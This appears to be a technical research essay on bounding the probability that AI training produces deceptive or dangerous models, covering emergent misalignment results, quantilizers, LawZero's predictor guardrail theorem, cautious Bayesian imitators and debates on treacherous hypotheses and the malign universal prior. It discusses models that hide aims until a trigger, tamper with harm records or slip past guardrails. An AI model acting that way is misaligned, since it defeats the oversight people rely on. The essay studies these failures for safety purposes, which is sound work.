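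Drake and Eberstadt found an exception when they trained all of Qwen2.5-32B's parameters on the insecure code. Only 0.3% of the model's answers were misaligned, and its activations moved slightly away from the misaligned direction. They suggest that a method with little capacity learns broad misbehaviour as a shortcut, while full training has enough capacity to learn the narrow task. If so, the heavy compression that gives a tight certificate might sometimes favour the broader and more harmful solution. But limiting rank isn't the same as limiting bits, and Drake and Eberstadt studied one model family, in some cases with a single training run.

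The result also depends on the data. Full training on bad medical advice did produce broad misbehaviour in more than a fifth of answers. Steering the model away from the misaligned direction during training raised the rate from about 24% to about 50%. If a single mechanism with a short description controlled the misbehaviour, blocking that mechanism should have lowered the rate.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give further evidence against a single switch. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training prompts in the original model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. A language model scored the answers, and its scores correlated with human scores at only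 about 0.6, but the pattern appeared in every combination.

Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Soligo and colleagues had reported that models trained on different harmful datasets developed very similar misaligned directions. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for medical and financial advice, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to depend heavily on which prompts the pretrained model treats as similar, so an estimate of the prior weight of emergent misalignment from one dataset may not apply to another.

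Conclusions about deceptive models are harder to draw from these experiments. The training data rewarded bad answers, and the models went on to give more of them, whereas a deceptive model would give good answers throughout training. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved so openly that a few ordinary questions revealed it. The experiments show that harmful behaviour can have a short description given a pretrained model, but they don't show that the same is true of a hidden aim together with the judgement to conceal it.

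An equivalent experiment on deception would need a training set that honest and deceptive models could fit equally well. Researchers would also need a reliable way to tell, after each training run, whether the model was honest or deceptive. Asking a model a few questions is enough to detect emergent misalignment, but a deceptive model would try to answer those questions as an honest one would.

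## Bounding the chance that training produces a dangerous model

To estimate the odds of deception, an analyst needs to know the prior probabilities of deceptive and honest models and how training changes each. Setting an upper limit on the chance of a dangerous model takes less information, because few training runs will produce one if such models are rare in the prior and training can't make them much more common.

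Let P be the starting distribution, usually the initialization distribution, and let A be the dangerous set, the models whose deployment would exceed a stated limit on harm. Q is now the distribution of models that training produces when developers repeat it with new random seeds. In a PAC-Bayes bound the analyst chooses Q, but here the training process determines it. Then

Q(A) ≤ P(A) × (largest value of Q(h)/P(h) among the models h in A)

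because Q(A) is the sum of Q(h) over the dangerous models, and each Q(h) is P(h) times its ratio. Suppose P(A) is 10⁻¹² and training makes no dangerous model more than 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start. Then at most one run in a billion produces a dangerous model.

One heavily enriched model is enough to spoil a limit on the largest ratio. An analyst might instead limit the KL divergence, which depends on the average log-ratio, not the largest ratio. The change-of-measure inequality from the PAC-Bayes proof turns this into a limit on Q(A). Let f(h) be ln(1/P(A)) if h is dangerous and zero otherwise. The average of f under Q is Q(A) ln(1/P(A)). The exponential of f is 1/P(A) on the dangerous set, which has probability P(A), and 1 everywhere else, so its average under P is less than 2. Therefore

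Q(A) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln 2] / ln(1/P(A))

With P(A) = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and a divergence of 100 nats, the KL limit allows Q(A) to be as high as 14.5%. This limit is almost exact. If training made every dangerous model about e⁶⁹¹ times as likely and kept the proportions among harmless models unchanged, 14.5% of runs would produce a dangerous model, and the divergence would be about 100 nats. If training instead made no model more than e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, Q(A) would be at most about 2⁻⁸⁵⁶. For the KL limit to be 1% at 100 nats, P(A) would have to be about 2⁻¹⁴⁵⁰⁰.

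### Quantilizers

The largest ratio is easy to find when developers do the selecting themselves. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, for an agent called a quantilizer. The agent starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

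Restricting the choice to the top-ranked fraction q of actions multiplies any action's probability by at most 1/q. If costs are never negative, the expected cost therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/q, or 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. Suppose a human trader's actions would crash the stock market once in a million times. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would crash it at most once in 10,000 times, even if its utility function counted only its winnings. An agent that always took the highest-ranked action would have no such limit. Taylor also shows that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected cost in this way.

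The guarantee is useful only if harmful actions are rare under the trusted distribution, and it weakens as the agent makes more decisions. If the agent quantilizes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

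Developers could select models similarly by drawing n random networks and keeping the one with the lowest loss. This would make no network more than n times as likely to be selected as it is in a single random draw. But Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for the small language model Pythia 31M suggests that finding a comparable network this way could take around 10^(3.6×10⁸) draws. With n that large, the bound would give no assurance, however rare dangerous networks plausibly are among random ones.

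Most of this enrichment is harmless, since it only makes accurate networks more common than inaccurate ones. A useful bound should exclude this harmless part and depend instead on whether training favours dangerous models over equally accurate safe ones.

### A predictor with a guardrail

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this kind in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It applies to Scientist AI, a design that the nonprofit LawZero is developing. The central component is a predictor that takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. For example, it might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

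The training target is the Bayesian posterior that follows from a broad prior over causal models of the world and a fixed dataset. This prior is separate from the initialization distribution, which assigns probabilities to networks rather than to causal models.

The dataset records measurements and proven theorems as facts, and most text as claims made by a named source. This should lead the predictor to explain why people write what they write, instead of imitating them and perhaps picking up their goals.

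Developers also name a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the predictor to estimate the probability of H if the answer is released and if it is withheld. If releasing the answer would raise the estimated log-odds of H by at least a threshold α, the system withholds it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds the answer.

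A predictor belongs to the dangerous set if its whole deployment, with this guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe compared with a system that never answers. This increase is calculated with the ideal posterior, so a predictor that matches the posterior doesn't count as dangerous just because the posterior underestimates a hazard.

### The theorem and its proof

Bengio and colleagues divide the possible values of the training loss into bands of equal width. Let Q_t be the distribution of predictors after t steps of training, so Q₀ is the initialization distribution P. The theorem uses two constants.

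- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization, or the maximum of P(A | B) over bands B.
- C_bad limits how much training raises that share within a band. For every step t and every band B, Q_t(A | B) ≤ C_bad · P(A | B).

The theorem also assumes that training can't reach any set of predictors to which initialization gives zero probability. Theorem 5.26 then says that at every step of training

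Q_t(A) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

The proof splits the probability of a dangerous predictor by band and applies the two definitions in turn:

Q_t(A) = Σ Q_t(A | B) Q_t(B) ≤ Σ C_bad · P(A | B) Q_t(B) ≤ C_bad · R_shell · Σ Q_t(B)

The probabilities Q_t(B) add up to one, which leaves the stated limit.

Suppose that in every band, at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at initialization, and that training raises this share at most a million-fold. Then R_shell = 10⁻⁹ and C_bad = 10⁶, so the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 10⁻³. If training could raise the share a billion-fold, the bound would be 1, which is vacuous.

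Training may move probability from high-loss bands to low-loss ones by any factor, because Q_t(B) drops out at the end. This removes the problem with drawing n networks, but all the difficulty is now in supplying the two constants, after which the theorem is only algebra. If there are finitely many bands, some finite C_bad always exists, since a share can't rise above 100%. But that value makes the product at least 1, so the bound is uninformative unless C_bad is much smaller.

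Without a bound on C_bad, Bengio and colleagues fall back on a simpler argument. The system becomes safe in the limit of unlimited training if the predictor converges to the ideal posterior and the guardrail works well enough when it uses that posterior. The theorem is meant to cover the predictors produced before that limit, including the one developers stop at.

### Training that ignores consequences

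The argument that C_bad is small depends on a restriction on training. A forecaster who can influence events can be right by making a prediction come true, as in LawZero's example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Consequence-invariant training is supposed to remove any reward for doing this. No part of the training process may reward, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause once released. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing between saved versions of the predictor by their error after deployment.

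The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and the guardrail depends on these forecasts. The training questions about these effects are hypothetical, such as how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer. The outcomes of real answers can enter a later dataset as ordinary records, but they can't affect the current training run.

Formally, if a relabelling of future events leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. One such relabelling swaps heads and tails in every future coin toss.

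Bengio and colleagues work through a case where a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released forecast affects the chance that it moves up. A predictor with the mirror symmetry must push the number down at −5 as strongly as it pushes it up at +5. It therefore can't steer the number to +10 from every starting point, because that would require an upward push at both −5 and +5. It could still steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection also applies only to predictors that have the symmetry themselves, but the requirement covers only the training process, and a randomly initialized network will almost certainly lack the symmetry.

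Among predictors in the same loss band, training can still favour some over others through properties that affect the optimiser, such as gradients and the curvature of the loss. The authors argue that none of these properties directly indicates whether a predictor is dangerous, so training could favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental correlation. They expect this correlation to be weak because dangerous predictors form a tiny set with a very particular pattern of errors.

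However, we can't calculate C_bad from the absence of a signal. The image classifier described earlier received no signal in favour of colour over shape, but it consistently went by colour. If we define A as the set of classifiers that go by colour, the product of C_bad and R_shell must be close to one. Going by colour is a simple rule that may have been common at the start, whereas a dangerous predictor is supposed to need a rare pattern. The argument for consequence-invariance therefore depends on the argument for rarity.

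### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, argue that a randomly initialized network won't have goals, because pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices and chance is unlikely to supply them. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, likewise says that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of predictors. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

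This is convincing for a typical random network, which can't predict anything either. But R_shell must also hold in the low-loss bands, so it also concerns the exceptional random networks that predict as well as a trained one. Such a network already encodes a lot of information about the world, including how people deceive each other. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they need the stronger claim that dangerous predictors stay rare at every level of loss.

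Their main illustration is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severe harm requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users, and that 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this an illustration and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The calculation therefore isn't evidence for any particular value of R_shell.

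An appendix gives a more careful argument. It bounds the share of dangerous predictors in a band after training by

exp(K + K_init + ln N − S)

S measures how rare a harmful pattern of errors would be if errors were spread evenly over all directions, and N is the number of harmful patterns. K_init corrects for the actual initialization, which may favour harmful patterns. K is the largest increase in the log-probability of danger that could come from learning the properties that affect the optimiser. The bound is small if S is much larger than the other three terms together.

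The authors expect S to be very large because the predictor can answer an astronomical number of questions, while only a few matter for H. In the idealized case, S is very large only if the harmful errors have to be unusually big. Suppose 10,000 questions matter. If the squared errors on them must average twice the typical squared error, S is only about 1,500 nats, however many other questions there are. If they must average 100 times the typical value, S is about 470,000 nats. The authors expect K to grow in proportion to the number of questions that matter. At 0.2 nats per question, K would be 2,000 nats, which is more than the first value of S but far less than the second.

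The paper's formula for this case has the two arguments of a divergence in the wrong order, which these figures correct. The printed formula can give an upper limit that is too low. For example, if 2 questions out of 1,000 matter, the chance that they account for at least 2% of the total squared error is 0.98⁴⁹⁹, or about 1 in 24,000, but the printed formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1.3 million. Theorem 5.26 doesn't use this formula.

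### Checking the constants

Bengio and colleagues say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. They suggest trying to refute a proposed value of R_shell by searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many in one band would show that the value is too low, but a search that found none would not certify the value, because it may have missed them.

Random sampling could in principle certify that the dangerous share of the band is at most 10⁻⁹, but 95% confidence would require about 3 billion random predictors from the band, none of them dangerous. Nobody can draw even one random network with a low loss. Trained networks can't replace these samples because they come from Q_t rather than P.

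Developers could also test the results of training directly, without using the theorem. If 3,000 independent training runs produced no dangerous predictor, the chance of getting one would be at most about 0.1%, the same limit as in the example above. That is too many runs for a large model, and developers would also need a reliable test for danger. By the paper's definition, such a test would have to compute the probability of H under the ideal posterior, which is intractable.

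The guardrail must also be adequate when it uses the ideal posterior. The limit on each answer doesn't guarantee this, because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose α is 0.01 and the system releases 1,000 answers, each just under the threshold. If the increases add, the log-odds of H rise by about 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues treat adequacy as a separate assumption, which someone must check for each deployment. If this assumption failed, predictors very close to the ideal posterior would generally be dangerous too. R_shell would then be near 1 in the lowest band, and better training would make a dangerous model more likely.

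Even if every premise holds, the theorem covers only one kind of failure. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that use the predictor as a component. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

### One cause for many errors

The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is calculated as if the 10,000 errors were independent. A single internal feature could cause all of them, for example by lowering every estimate of harm when a certain topic comes up. The share of predictors that are dangerous is then at least the share that have this feature.

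Carlsmith estimates that about 50 bits can pick out one concept in a large model, which gives a rough idea of the difference. If each bit halves the share, a feature that takes 50 bits to specify appears in about one predictor in 10¹⁵. With C_bad at a million, the bound would still be only 10⁻⁹. But it would become vacuous if training supplied 50 bits of enrichment, compared with roughly 66,000 under the independent estimate.

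The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that such shared causes exist, since changing a language model's activations along one direction increased misaligned answers to unrelated questions. That evidence applies only partly to LawZero's predictor, which would not begin as an ordinary pretrained language model, as those models did. Researchers had also trained those models on harmful data.

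The guardrail can fail in a simple and common way. It compares two estimates from the same predictor, one for releasing an answer and one for staying silent. If the predictor ignored this difference, the two estimates would be equal, so the increase would always be zero and the system would release every answer for any positive α. This can happen without a hidden aim if the predictor fails to learn that released answers have effects. Such a predictor could easily belong to the dangerous set if it had learned enough chemistry and its users asked about toxins.

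Bengio and colleagues would probably call this an honest mistake, which they place outside their scope, but their definition of the dangerous set doesn't exclude it. They require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, so a predictor with this defect should have a noticeably higher loss. The higher loss moves the predictor to another band but doesn't make it rare there, and R_shell is a maximum over all bands. The appendix's version of the bound is better here because it weights each band by how likely training is to be in it.

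The paper doesn't discuss a single shared feature by name, and its closest reply is about an inner optimiser, a part of the network that pursues its own goal. The authors say that causing H still requires a structured pattern of wrong harm estimates, whatever produces the errors, and they argue that few predictors in any band have such a pattern. Any enrichment would again have to come from an accidental correlation.

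They add that the pattern would be hard to hide. A second component, the Explainer, proposes written intermediate statements, and the predictor assigns each one a probability. An inner optimiser would have to show up in these explanations or keep making errors that the loss penalises. Answers that steered towards H would also tend to conflict with the predictor's answers to paraphrases and to logically related questions. The authors concede that some internal representations might never be put into words, so they don't claim to have solved ELK.

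This reply works better against scattered errors than against a consistent one. If a predictor wrongly classifies a compound as harmless, its answers will match across paraphrases, each with a coherent explanation. The design encourages a single error to affect many answers, because one latent fact is supposed to explain many observations.

The loss may not penalize the errors much either. Suppose questions about harm receive 10% of the training weight, spread evenly over 10¹² questions, and H depends on 10,000 of them. Those 10,000 have a combined weight of one in a billion, so even large errors on all of them would hardly change the loss.

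The reply also counts patterns of answers, while initialization draws network parameters. A network has far fewer parameters than there are questions it can answer, so its errors on different questions can't all be independent. In the appendix's bound, this dependence belongs in K_init, for which the paper gives no general limit. The paper warns that the rarity could collapse if harmful errors lie along directions that take up a lot of volume and barely change the loss. A shared feature that affects only rarely tested questions might be such a direction.

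They propose an experiment in which researchers choose a measurable stand-in for danger, collect predictors with nearly equal losses, and test whether gradients, curvature or the optimiser's state predict which ones have that property. If these signals predict it well, K is large, at least for that stand-in. One natural stand-in is whether a predictor's harm estimates change at all when the question says that the answer will be released.

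## Guarantees that rest on the prior weight of the truth

The theorem about LawZero's predictor measures danger with an ideal posterior and takes that posterior as given. Older results address whether such a posterior ends up close to the truth. These results allow each observation to depend on all earlier ones. Instead of independence, they assume realizability, which means that the process generating the data is among the hypotheses and has positive prior weight.

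### A bound on total loss

Suppose each hypothesis ν gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations and has a prior weight w(ν). The Bayesian mixture is the weighted average of these probabilities:

ξ(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w(ν) ν(x₁…xₙ)

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for the true process μ. Taking logarithms gives

−ln ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≤ −ln μ(x₁…xₙ) + ln(1/w(μ))

The left-hand side is the mixture's total log-loss when it predicts the observations one at a time. This loss exceeds that of a predictor that uses the true process μ by at most ln(1/w(μ)), for every sequence of any length. If μ has prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total excess is at most 69.3 nats.

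The Occam bound contains a similar logarithm, but it uses the prior weight of the trained model. An analyst can calculate that weight from the compressed file, whereas nobody knows the prior weight of the truth. The inequality also holds with any other hypothesis in place of μ, so if the truth isn't on the list, the mixture still predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis on it, though that hypothesis may predict poorly.

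Solomonoff's theorem turns the bound on loss into a bound on errors. Averaged over sequences drawn from μ, the excess loss equals the sum of the KL divergences between the true and predicted probabilities at each step. For yes-or-no observations, Pinsker's inequality then gives

Σₜ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ ½ ln(1/w(μ))

where ξₜ and μₜ are the probabilities that the mixture and the truth give to "yes" at step t. With the universal prior, the right-hand side is about a third of the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ it is 34.7, so the mixture's probability is off by 0.5 or more at no more than 139 steps on average, however long the sequence runs.

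The theorem doesn't restrict when those steps occur. Suppose a rival hypothesis has nearly all the prior weight and agrees with the truth until one decisive question, such as whether a certain reply would help someone release a pathogen. The mixture's predictions nearly match the rival's, so at that question it may give the right answer a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This uses up the whole 69.3 nats. After that, the rival loses its weight and the mixture predicts perfectly, but the company has already released the reply.

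### Keeping the truth under consideration

Three designs are meant to prevent this by letting every plausible hypothesis influence what the system does. This works only if the true hypothesis remains plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) states the result that all three rely on. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior weight.

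The proof relies on the fact that when the data come from the true hypothesis, the reciprocal of its posterior weight doesn't rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this reciprocal to a share price. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever growing 1/δ-fold, an investor could expect a profit by buying at the start and selling when it did, which is impossible if the price doesn't rise on average. With a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ = 0.01, the posterior weight of the truth therefore stays above about 8 × 10⁻³³ with at least 99% probability.

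This argument fails without realizability. Suppose one hypothesis is right about harm but slightly wrong about everyday observations, which adds 0.001 nats to its expected log loss on each one. Another is exactly right about everyday observations but wrong about harm. After 100,000 everyday observations, the odds have typically shifted toward the second by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Realizability rules out this outcome by assuming that some hypothesis on the list is right about both.

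### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that learns to act like a particular person, the demonstrator, in a world that never restarts. The program ranks models of the demonstrator by posterior weight and selects each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any selected model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the program asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability.

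Suppose one model assigns probability 0.9 to the demonstrator approving a request, and another assigns 0.6. The imitator approves the request with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3.

With probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight, the true model is among those the imitator takes seriously at every step. As long as it is, the imitator never chooses an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If q is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act, an action is at most 1 + q times as likely overall as it would be if the demonstrator always acted. With q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of ten actions is therefore at most 2.6 times as likely, and an action that the demonstrator would never take has probability zero.

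An imitator that always asked would satisfy this trivially, so Cohen and colleagues also limit the asking. Over the imitator's whole life, the expected sum of q³ is at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of available actions. Because α has to be smaller than w, this grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. The table gives values for two actions, with α set so that the truth stays under consideration with 99% probability.

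| Prior weight of the truth | Mixture's total excess loss | α | Limit on the sum of q³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 6.9 nats | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 69.3 nats | 8 × 10⁻³³ | 10¹²⁸ |

Even the first limit would let an imitator that makes one decision per second ask every time for more than a trillion years.

Another theorem bounds the probability that the imitator causes a bad event, given the probability that the demonstrator causes it. The bound goes to zero as the demonstrator's probability does, but extremely slowly. With the values in the first row and 1,000 steps, it falls below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause less than once in about 10^(1.6×10⁸) attempts.

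In practice, the imitator may need far less help. Cohen and colleagues tested it as a travel agent choosing restaurant features for three fussy clients, with about half a million possible demonstrators and α = 10⁻¹⁴. About 12,300 of the 32,768 steps called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help about 487 times on average over 20 runs, and no client left. However, the test was designed so that the list included the true demonstrator, and the models differed in ways that would soon show up in ordinary recommendations.

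The demonstrator has to stay available indefinitely and act safely in any situation where the imitator is uncertain. The theorems about events also require the world to respond in the same way whoever acts. Cohen and colleagues suggest raising w by letting the demonstrator make every choice for an initial period. If each choice ruled out models holding half the remaining weight, the weight of the truth would double at each step, and about 100 steps would make up for a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But a model that copies the demonstrator until some later trigger would have the same odds against the truth after this period as before.

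### An agent that avoids causing anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that pursues rewards, so it can do better than its human mentor, which an imitator isn't meant to do. The agent takes the most probable models of the world until they cover a fraction β of the posterior, then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. If every policy has a worst-case reward of zero, it lets the mentor choose. It also sometimes defers when, under a model drawn at random from the posterior, the mentor would do much better.

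Let E be an event that has never happened. Imagine a world μ_E that is exactly like the real one until E happens, after which every reward is zero forever. Until then, no observation can favour the real world over μ_E. If μ_E is among the models under consideration, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

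(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

Here, a bad hypothesis that the data can't rule out keeps the agent cautious, whereas in the argument about two classifiers with the same risk, such a model made the certificate uninformative. Nobody has to define E or even be able to recognise it, as long as some model on the list can detect it.

The theorem assumes that the real world is on the list and that real rewards never fall below some positive amount. Suppose the real world has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and describing E takes another 20 bits. β must then be within about 7.5 × 10⁻³⁹ of 1 to keep the probability of failure below 1%. With β that close to 1, the agent takes seriously almost every hypothesis it hasn't refuted. It also avoids harmless novelties that take 20 bits or fewer to describe, unless the mentor tries them first.

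If the mentor's policy is also on a list of possible policies, the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter don't bound how long this takes.

No level of pessimism guarantees that the agent will behave like its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward. The agent chooses the higher-reward action more than half the time, so an outside observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the coin is biased. This would rarely happen if a fair coin decided every choice. The theorem allows it because the mentor may make the choice that finally convinces the observer. A human mentor could similarly, without noticing, take the final action that leads to some harm.

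### Blocking actions by the worst plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to a guardrail that checks actions proposed by another system. The guardrail selects theories of the world by the imitator's rule. Each selected theory gives a probability that the action causes harm, and the guardrail uses the highest. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth is among the selected theories at every step, so the true probability of harm never exceeds this maximum for any action.

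The paper also gives two bounds that avoid searching this set. One assumes independent data and uses the single theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. It holds once there are enough data, but the theorem doesn't give the required amount. The other divides that product by δ times the prior weight of the truth and can easily exceed 100%.

The main drawback is excessive caution. With a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ = 0.01, as many as 10³² equally probable theories could each be enough to block an action. A theory that wrongly predicts harm may also never be tested, because the guardrail blocks the actions that would refute it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in the pessimistic agent's design.

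One experiment tested the guardrail on a game with ten levers and 1,024 equally probable theories about what the levers paid. A payout above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. The theorem is informative here only if α is below 1/1,024. The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to zero, but when α was close to one it blocked little and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged over the theories.

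Small risks can also add up, as with LawZero's guardrail. Even with the true theory, allowing 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion would give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

This design needs no demonstrator, but people have to supply data about harm. One theory might be that the harm signal reports actual harm, and another that it reports whatever the recording system outputs. The two make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the recording, so untampered records never favour the first. If tampering did occur, the data would favour the second. With a small enough α, the guardrail uses both theories, so it could block the first act of tampering if that act is harmful under the first theory.

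### Rivals that outweigh the truth

Cohen announced the imitation result in a post called *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. In the comments, Paul Christiano described a case in which any safe learner would need about 1/w queries, where w is the prior weight of the truth. There are N equally probable hypotheses about the demonstrator, only one of them correct, and N decisions to make. On one decision, all N − 1 wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, only one wrong hypothesis fails to predict the correct action. The hypotheses split N − 1 to 1 every time, and the learner can't tell when the majority is wrong, so it has to ask about all N decisions. Christiano thought w might be below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a realistic model of a person.

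Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, replied with a scheme that depends on a more favourable quantity. The scheme assumes that the truth has prior weight at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have weight at most ε. For a yes-or-no decision, the learner adds up the weight of the surviving hypotheses on each side. It answers by itself if one side has no weight left, or if one side leads by more than ε, because removing the malign hypotheses then couldn't change the result. Otherwise it asks.

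At first, each query eliminates about half of the surviving weight. Once this weight falls to about ε, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The total number of queries is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, or around 1,100 when ε = 2⁻⁹⁰ and δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But the scheme assumes that the hypotheses are deterministic and that ε and δ are known.

Christiano accepted the analysis but thought ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that in a model described by a trillion bits, it wouldn't be surprising if the intended version took 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Cohen guessed that the treacherous version would be longer, because it has to compute the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano answered that the shortest way to compute something may be a program that writes and runs another program, so the treacherous version could be shorter than the truth-computing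 program it runs.

According to *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, nobody knows how to prove a lower bound on the complexity of a goal-seeking hypothesis relative to an ordinary one. The difference is uncertain by a few dozen bits, and the same uncertainty affects estimates of how likely deception is. Here, the difference determines how often a human must answer and whether answering that often is feasible.

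### Is the universal prior malign?

In 2016, Christiano gave a reason to expect large rivals, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops his argument. The universal prior favours short programs, some of which may simulate whole universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes and realise that others use the universal prior to make decisions. They could then make their universe output accurate predictions of someone else's observations, and change the predictions when an important decision depended on them.

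This matters only if such a program is about as short as the true explanation, or shorter. A true explanation must specify the laws of physics and also the location of the observer's data within the universe, which could take many bits. The simulated beings would look for places where predictions influence important decisions, so their program may need fewer bits to locate the same data. If it were 50 bits shorter in total, it would have about 10¹⁵ times the prior weight of the truth, and accurate early predictions would preserve that ratio.

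The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. They could simulate users of a computable approximation, but someone would then have to show that influencing the approximation also influences the real prior. The simulation might also have to contain their own universe, and it would run more slowly than that universe, so by the time they found the point where someone reads their output, that point would be in their own distant past. A practical approximation would probably penalise slow programs too, and simulations of universes are very slow.

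One commenter replied that the beings needn't simulate the whole procedure, just as an expert on a panel of ten can often guess how a government decides whom to trust, and exploit this, without building a copy of the government. Another commenter blamed a confused hypothetical rather than the argument, since everything depends on how a user gets access to an uncomputable prior.

The objection is strong against the literal story of simulated beings, but any family of hypotheses that predicts well until a decisive moment raises ε/δ and makes the guarantees worse, whether or not it contains such beings. Kosoy proposed removing one source of the problem by giving every hypothesis a large fixed allowance for locating the data, so that malign hypotheses would gain no advantage from that step. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior.

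### From Bayesian learners to trained networks

All three designs consult several hypotheses, while gradient descent usually produces one network. Evan Hubinger objected that *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* assumed the problem away by supposing that the trained model was a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew this objection when another commenter explained that the Bayesian updating represented the training process, but he still thought most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian inference. If training finds roughly the single most probable model, it doesn't supply the other leading hypotheses. Retraining from other random seeds may not help, because networks trained the same way tend to behave alike and could all share the same fault.

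Kosoy expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference with some rich prior, although proving this would be hard. She suggested training a network on many artificial worlds drawn from a simplicity prior, rewarding it for accurate predictions and letting it ask instead of predicting. If the real world were another draw from that prior, a deceptive network couldn't distinguish deployment from training, so its failures would show up in training too.

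Hubinger answered that a competitive system would have to read real text, from which it would learn the date and much else about its situation. Kosoy took this as an objection to realizability, and concluded that realizability was the main weakness of the approach, rather than the gap between Bayesian inference and deep learning. Hubinger agreed that, given her definition, realizability was the difficulty, but doubted that the assumption could hold in practice.

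Both problems seem serious. Without several independent hypotheses, the designs have no disagreement to detect, and even a perfect Bayesian learner needs the truth among its hypotheses. Kosoy's proposal also depends heavily on the prior weight of the truth. If a network is tested in n artificial worlds and never fails, its average failure rate over the prior is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. But the real world is a single world, and if its weight is w, the failure rate there could be as high as 3/(nw). For a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, limiting that rate to 1% would take about 4 × 10³² artificial worlds.
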